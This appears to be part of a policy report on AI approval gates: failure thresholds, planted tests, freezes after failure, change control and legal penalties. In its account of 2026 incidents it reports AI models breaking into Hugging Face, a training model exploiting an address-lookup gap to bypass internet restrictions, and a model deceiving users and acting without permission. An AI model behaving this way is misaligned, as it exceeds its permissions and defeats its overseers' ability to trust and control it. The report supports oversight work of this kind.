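
### The cost of each error

A false alarm may delay a launch by weeks, and after a second one the staff may stop taking the watcher seriously. After a missed failure, the company keeps sending models through a gate that doesn't work. To compare two cut-offs, the watcher can estimate:

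expected cost = (chance the gate is sound × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm) + (chance it has failed × missed-failure rate × cost of a missed failure)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the gate has failed, and count the harm from one false alarm as 1. If a missed failure is five times as harmful, the expected harm is 0.11 for "seven or fewer" and 0.22 for "eight or fewer", so the watcher should choose seven. If a missed failure is 50 times as harmful, the figures are 0.60 and 0.32, so "eight or fewer" is better despite its many false alarms. The two thresholds have equal expected harm when a missed failure is about 18 times as harmful as a false alarm. If it is less than about twice as harmful, "six or fewer" is best.

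The failure threshold should vary from gate to gate. A company might accept "seven or fewer" for a minor product release. A stricter threshold makes sense before a model starts work on its successor, because a missed failure at that point could also make the evidence for the next approval unreliable.

More tests would reduce both errors. With 20 tests and failure at 14 or fewer, about 1% of sound gates would fail and 2% of failed gates would pass. But approvers who see 36 real updates a year would soon notice 20 fake ones.

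A warning level gets some of the same benefit with fewer tests. Suppose the watcher declares failure at six or fewer out of ten, and treats exactly seven as a warning that leads to ten more tests. Failure then follows if the approvers stop seven or fewer of the second ten. The chance of a false alarm is:

1.3% + (5.7% × 7.0%) ≈ 1.7%

Here 5.7% is the chance that a sound gate stops exactly seven. The two rounds together would miss about 6% of failed gates. That is nearly as few as a single threshold at seven would miss, with only a quarter of the false alarms, and most years need no extra tests. In practice, the two rounds would miss more failed gates, because approvers who know about the warning will be looking for tests.

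### Thresholds for a company with four major decisions a year

The following thresholds are for M's company, which makes four major gate decisions and approves 36 smaller updates a year. A committee of five makes the decisions. Each row covers a calendar year.

| Measure | Warning | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions in use without approval | One small update that the responsible team found and reported within a week | Any other case |
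| Deliberation records | One record lacks a required item | One record is missing, or someone changed it after the vote |
| Approvals that break a written criterion | None; one case is already a failure | One |
| Ten planted tests among the small updates | Approvers stop seven | Approvers stop six or fewer |
| Re-review of the four major decisions | Both reviewers would have refused one | Both would have refused two or more |
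| Private interviews with the five approvers | One says the committee couldn't have refused the last major release | Two or more say so |

The lenient treatment of small bypasses, which doesn't extend to major releases, is based on the NRC's new rule on faults that operators identify themselves. Without this leniency, an engineer who noticed an unapproved update would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

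The re-review row covers matters of judgment, and a refusal counts only if the approvers can't point to a good reason they had at the time. Suppose two reviewers would still wrongly refuse one sound approval in 20. In a year with four decisions, the chance of at least one wrong refusal would be about 19%, but the chance of two or more would be only 1.4%, so one refusal is treated as a warning.

The company also needs some rules for counting:

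- If the company prevents the watcher from completing a measurement, that row counts as a failure.
- A warning stays open until the watcher has confirmed the repair, even if the next result is good.
- Three open warnings with different causes count as a failure. Several warnings with the same cause count as one.
- The watcher declares failure as soon as a result crosses the line. If the approvers miss their fourth planted test in May, nobody needs to wait for the other tests.

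The third rule is close to the one the NRC abandoned, but it seems worth having here because a sound gate would rarely break it. With the error rates above, and an assumed 5% chance for each of the other three warnings, a sound gate would get at least one warning in about a third of years. It would get three in only about 0.3% of years, provided the warnings are independent. The limit on shared causes matters because one rushed launch could produce a thin record, a doubtful re-review and an unhappy approver.

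Together, the planted tests, re-reviews and combined warnings would fail a sound gate in just over 3% of years. The interviews could raise this rate, since an approver may exaggerate.

Under these thresholds, the gate in the earlier internal audit would have failed immediately, because the auditors found two unapproved versions that the responsible teams hadn't reported. Neither the auditors' rating nor management's promise to repair the gate would have changed that.

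Many companies would probably miss the rate thresholds in their first year. They could collect results for a year before those thresholds take effect, then use the results to replace the guesses of 90% and 50%. The rule that bypassing a major gate counts as a failure can apply immediately. Any later change to a threshold should apply only to results that nobody has seen yet.

### Gaming and box-ticking

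People who know the exact threshold may try to meet the number instead of serving its purpose. The auditors in Gujarat reported an implausible number of plants just inside the pollution limit. At an AI company, managers could press for planted flaws that are easier to catch or call a major release an update. Approvers could protect their score by refusing anything unusual. A watcher who has filled in all six rows may also overlook a serious problem that isn't in the table.

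The risk is greatest when the organisation being tested can influence how hard the test is. The NRC has run mock attacks on nuclear plants since 1991. *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that by 2028 plant operators will run these exercises while the NRC observes. Operators can already choose to write the detailed scenario, although the Morgan Lewis summary notes that the NRC still picks the targets and attack routes and reviews the result. Operators may run the exercises honestly, but the same score would mean less if the attacks became easier.

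The PCAOB requires auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them. A watcher can likewise vary the type and timing of planted flaws while still publishing the pass mark. The watcher can also mix in sound submissions to catch approvers who reject anything unusual.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent, but some discretion for the watcher could help. The watcher could declare a gate failed for a reason that isn't in the table, if it explained why in writing, but could not pass a gate that had crossed a threshold. The NRC's Column 5 also relies on judgment, since no number of findings defines it and the agency can order a shutdown when it loses confidence in an operator.

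Leaving the thresholds unwritten would be worse, because no result would clearly count as a failure. People can find an explanation for each bad result, and shortly before a launch the explanation usually sounds good enough. They can also loosen an unwritten standard without noticing. When the NRC dropped its written rule on White findings, the commissioners had to vote, and Crowell could record his objection because everyone knew what the old rule was.

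## Who sets the thresholds, declares failure and enforces the consequences

Somebody has to write a gate's threshold, decide on any later changes to it, declare that the gate has failed when a bad result comes in, and stop the next approval. A company that gives all four powers to the same person gains little by writing the threshold down.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends for or against a change to the rules, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Decisions about models follow the same process. The advisory group also oversees whether the company follows the framework. The board can reverse a decision, but only if it notices a problem.

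### Four powers and who could hold them

| Power | Company | Board committee | Standards body | Regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write the threshold | Knows which tests are practical, but may pick ones it expects to pass | Can put safety before profit, but needs staff to explain the technical detail | Can hold every company to the same line, but members may settle for a weak one | Answers to the public, but works slowly and may lack expertise |
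| Change it | Can react within days, including the days before a launch | Can refuse a convenient change, but management decides what it hears | Needs wide agreement, which blocks convenient changes and delays urgent ones | Usually has to give reasons, but may change course after an election |
| Declare it crossed | Sees the evidence first and has most reason to explain it away | Has authority over managers, but may have taken part in the approval | Can compare companies, but depends on them for records | Can demand records, but may act for political reasons |
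| Act | Can stop a model in minutes, but loses money by doing so | Can overrule the chief executive, but meets only occasionally | Can withdraw a certificate, but can't switch anything off | Can order changes and impose fines, but often arrives late |

Events in August 2026 are a good argument for taking the power to set thresholds away from individual companies. OpenAI had paused some of its training after its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found evidence that its models had breached real systems during tests. Both companies may have judged correctly, since their controls differ, but outsiders had no common threshold to apply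 to both.

A standards body could write the rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form one by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It would need voting members from outside the industry, or the companies would be writing their own rules.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies and national laboratories define hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each, and publish them within six months. The levels would be based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards. The proposal concerns dangerous models rather than careless approvers, but the same agencies could also set a minimum standard for gates.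 That standard would have to be public, unlike the criteria behind the US government's interventions of June 2026.

It seems best for an outside body to set a minimum standard that companies may exceed, and for the monitor to declare when a gate has fallen below it. The company's own systems should then block the next approval automatically, because no outsider can do that as quickly.

### Whether approvers should hold any of these powers

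For most of the four powers, a simple rule works well: nobody who approves models may hold them. The five approvers at M's company know which planted flaws are realistic, so whoever sets the threshold should ask their opinion, but the approvers shouldn't choose their own pass mark. They also shouldn't decide whether they have failed, although they must be free to report that they have.

The rule doesn't work when someone has to act quickly. An approver who learns at two in the morning that M is attacking an outside system should stop M immediately, without first looking for a director who took no part in the approval.

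A better rule would let any approver stop a model or tighten a threshold, but would not let any approver restart a model after a failure, loosen a threshold or declare the gate sound. Stopping a model or tightening a threshold by mistake causes delay, while a mistake with the other powers can let a dangerous model through. Under this rule, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could keep its power to halt releases, but other independent directors would have to decide when a failed gate could reopen.

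### How Anthropic and OpenAI changed their rules

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that get stricter as models become more dangerous. The company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force didn't define ASL-4 as promised.

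Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was nearing the next level, and that these were missing.

Anthropic has a fair defence on timing, because it changed the rule seven months before the release. It also applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. Its board had to approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the main list of past versions didn't mention that Anthropic had dropped the promise, so readers had to find this in a separate document showing the edits.

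In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks all leading developers should do. Anthropic also dropped an earlier promise to stop training if adequate safeguards weren't ready. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on. That may be true, but Anthropic itself decided whether the argument justified dropping its promise.

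OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar escape clause, which allows the company to adjust its safeguards in response to a rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a one-sentence version of this clause. The full text is stricter because it requires OpenAI to first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, then meet conditions on overall risk, public disclosure and staying safer than the rival. It is also broader in one respect, because it can apply when a rival has developed a dangerous system but not released it.

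OpenAI decides whether it has met these conditions. It must share information to support its claim that its safeguards are still stronger, but the text doesn't require it to do so before releasing the model. An outside auditor should confirm that all the conditions are met before release. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, so it could add this requirement.

A different problem arose at the Critical threshold, which a model may have reached before OpenAI finished updating its framework. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for that level. On 7 August 2026, it determined that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, and it confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Between those dates, it was still rewriting the framework. It set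 stricter security requirements, let Astra work that met them continue, and kept a large part of the rest on hold.

Tightening the rules was probably the right response. But OpenAI was writing the standard in the same weeks that it was deciding which work met it, so outsiders can't tell whether the standard shaped those decisions or the other way around.

### Rules for changing a threshold

California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's May 2026 framework follows this timetable. At OpenAI, the advisory group and various executives may propose changes, the legal department runs the process, and the board's safety committee sees material changes "for oversight".

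On these terms, a company could loosen a threshold on Monday, approve a model under it on Tuesday and explain itself the following month. A failure threshold needs stricter change control:

- The company sends the proposed change to the watcher, the independent directors and the regulator at least 30 days before it takes effect.
- It publishes the old and new wording side by side, with its reasons and the name of whoever proposed the change. It also applies the new wording to the past year's results and states which of them would have come out differently.
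- It can't loosen a threshold while a decision is pending. A decision counts as pending from the start of the model's training, because managers can often guess the test results long before the vote.
- A stricter threshold can take effect at once.

Suppose M's training begins in January, while the company's ten-hour rule on weapon instructions is in force. In April, the company decides for good scientific reasons that eight hours is enough. M still has to meet the ten-hour rule, but a successor whose training begins in June can use the eight-hour rule. If testers need nine hours to get the instructions from M, the company has to improve its safeguards or wait.

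Sometimes the old rule will be plainly wrong, for example because a test turns out to measure the wrong thing. Directors who take no part in approvals could then allow an exception for one model, provided an outside auditor agrees in writing.

### What should happen after a gate fails

Suppose that in early May the approvers at M's company miss their fourth planted test of the year, and the gate has therefore failed under the thresholds set earlier. The company should already have agreed to the following steps.

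| Deadline | Step | Who is responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same hour | Declare failure in writing | Watcher |
| Same hour | Block every new approval at this gate | Deployment system, automatically |
| 24 hours | Tell the whole board and the regulator | Watcher |
| Two days | Mark recent approvals as provisional | Watcher |
| Three weeks | Re-review those approvals | People who took no part in them |
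| Before reopening | Repair the cause and pass a new test | Management repairs; outside auditor tests |

The freeze applies only to the gate that failed, because managers would fight every declaration of failure if each one stopped the whole company. Engineers can still train and test models in sandboxes and release emergency fixes that only make safeguards stricter.

Every approval granted since the gate last passed a full check becomes provisional. If that check was in December, the company has to reopen its decisions on about 12 small updates and one or two major releases. Two reviewers should read each file separately, and they should start with the major releases. At two days per small update, one pair would need 24 working days for the small updates, while two pairs working in parallel would need 12.

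SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but a failed planted test wouldn't normally count as one because it hasn't harmed anyone. A company can close this gap by promising in its published framework to report gate failures. Breaking that promise would violate SB 53.

The test for reopening is harder to design than the original planted tests because approvers have no real submissions during the freeze, so they will know that every file is a test. If every file were flawed, they could pass by refusing everything. The auditor should therefore mix ten flawed files with ten sound ones and require at least eight correct decisions on each kind. Someone tossing a coin would pass only about 0.3% of the time. Since people are also more careful when they know they are being tested, secret tests should resume once the gate reopens, and an outsider should countersign approvals for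 the first few months.

### Models already in use

Some of the models a failed gate approved may still be safe. Withdrawing all of them would hurt customers and could create risks for a hospital or power company that relies on one. But leaving everything unchanged would mean trusting the failed gate's approvals.

While M's approval is provisional, the company should not offer M to new customers or connect it to more tools. It should also monitor M more closely and keep the previous version ready as a replacement. If the re-reviewers find that M breaks a written criterion on severe harm, the company should suspend it that day. If they find a smaller fault, M can stay in use with tighter limits while engineers fix the fault.

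M should also stop working on its successor until the re-review is finished. This restriction may cost the company more than any other, so the company needs to agree to it in advance.

None of this helps if the company has published M's weights, because it can't recall copies others have downloaded. Publishing weights therefore needs the strictest gate.

### Who may overrule a freeze

Someone will eventually have a good reason to ask for an exception. For example, a blocked model might be the only one able to find a flaw that criminals are already exploiting. Neither the chief executive nor anyone else who approves models should grant the exception.

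A majority of the independent directors outside the approval process could suspend the freeze that follows a gate's failure, but only for one model and one stated use, and for no more than 14 days. They should give written reasons to the watcher and the regulator. The gate would remain failed, and the record would show that they had made an exception. A regulator with the legal power to do so could refuse the exception or extend the freeze.

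### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's own actions are the best public evidence of how a leading company behaves when its controls fail.

| What OpenAI stopped | Reason | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the July break-in: models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident | OpenAI cleared each workload separately |
| By mid-August: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The incident, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Work resumed after two weeks |
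| By mid-August: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Too little evidence of alignment | Still on hold on 18 August, with no restart date |
| Late September: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A model got around internet restrictions | Work resumed on 1 October |
| 28 September: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and acting without permission | OpenAI dropped this version |

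In every case where work resumed, OpenAI had decided both to stop it and to restart it. Its decisions to stop look better than its decisions to restart.

In the September incident, a model in training was supposed to identify the person behind a blog post. When its searches failed, it used a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. Because this was false, OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training of its other most capable models. It said it would resume training the others only after confirming the repair and making further attempts to break its own defences, and that it would never resume training the model involved.

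An approval gate could use the same principle, so that an approval lapses as soon as an important assumption behind it turns out to be false. The pause was also useful. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that AI agents OpenAI used to attack its training environments after the Hugging Face incident found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited internet access.

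But the run took far too long to stop. In August, OpenAI had announced that staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that in September the monitoring system flagged the model within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. An automatic stop had failed, and staff were confused about whether the run should have ended. By November, OpenAI had a central system that could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, though someone still has to give that order.

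The public learned on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier. Exame points out that OpenAI itself judged the protections good enough. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access until better safeguards justify restoring it. Nobody can check whether that condition has been met because, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes, the company hasn't described what those safeguards would be.

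The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is different because the controls appear to have worked. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model deceived users about its actions more than its predecessor had, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The decision is strong evidence that people at OpenAI can refuse to release a model, but weaker evidence that they could stop a flagship launch, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company could skip a version without much harm. OpenAI also hasn't published the standard it applied.

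On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines include blocking thresholds for models that recognise when they are being tested, records that nobody can alter, and automatic pauses, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The November rules cover internal use and release, which the guidelines don't, but leave the decisions to OpenAI's own staff, with oversight from the board's safety committee.

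### What the law can impose

SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can incur this fine by withholding documents or refusing access to a model, as well as by breaking the AI Act's safety rules.

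These amounts create very different incentives. Suppose a company skips a required review to launch a model a week early and gains $70 million, at $10 million a day. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter it, even if the company were certain to pay. If its worldwide turnover is $20 billion, the highest European fine is $600 million. That would outweigh the gain if the chance of paying it were more than about 12%.

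None of these laws makes a failed gate an offence. In California, a company's failure thresholds have legal force if it puts them in its published framework, which gives the company a reason to keep them vague. Singer and colleagues note that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so regulators there will face the same problem. They could solve it by requiring measurable failure thresholds in every framework.

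California also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A lawsuit filed four months after a break-in can't freeze the next approval in time, but it could eventually force the company to produce records of who allowed the tests and what they knew.

The White House Accord still has no penalties, and Stan reports that the pledges remain voluntary even with the new deadlines.

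### When a penalty is too costly to use

A severe penalty can deter a company less than a mild one if it makes watchers reluctant to declare failure. If declaring failure would stop all development for ten weeks, a watcher will look hard for a reason to call the result a warning. Suppose, using invented figures, that watchers declare 90% of real failures when the penalty is a one-week freeze, but only 5% when it is a ten-week shutdown. The company then loses an average of 0.9 weeks per real failure under the mild rule and 0.5 weeks under the severe one.

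*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues against proposals to halt a company's development whenever outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a very capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on disputed judgments while under great pressure to let the company continue. Westover expects that they would end up approving dangerous work.

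This is a serious objection to any halt that depends on an auditor's overall opinion. It is weaker against a failure threshold based on missing records or planted tests, because the watcher only has to report a count. Separating the finding from the penalty also helps, because a watcher who reports that the approvers stopped six of ten flawed files isn't personally choosing to delay a launch.

Graded responses also make it easier to declare failure. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the general case in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), arguing that regulators should usually begin with persuasion and move to harsher measures if a company doesn't cooperate. The US nuclear regulator's Action Matrix likewise ties stronger responses to worse results. For approval gates, the steps could be:

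| Result | Minimum response |
| --- | --- |
| Warning | Repair by an agreed date, which the watcher confirms |
| Failure that the company found and reported itself | Freeze, re-review and reopening test, but no fine |
| Failure that the watcher found | The same, plus a public notice and an outside countersignature for six months |
| Second failure within a year | New approvers; regulator must agree to reopening |
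| Hidden bypass or falsified record | Regulator investigates and can seek the highest fine; those responsible lose any role in approvals |

Managers will always argue for the mildest step, so these steps have to be minimums. The watcher or regulator may impose a stricter one with written reasons, but nobody may impose a milder one without using the procedure for overruling a freeze.

At the gate before work on a successor model, even a warning should lead first to a freeze. Westover compares waiting for a dangerous model to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. A short freeze at that gate delays some of the company's research, but if the freeze comes late, an unsound model could already have helped to build the next one.
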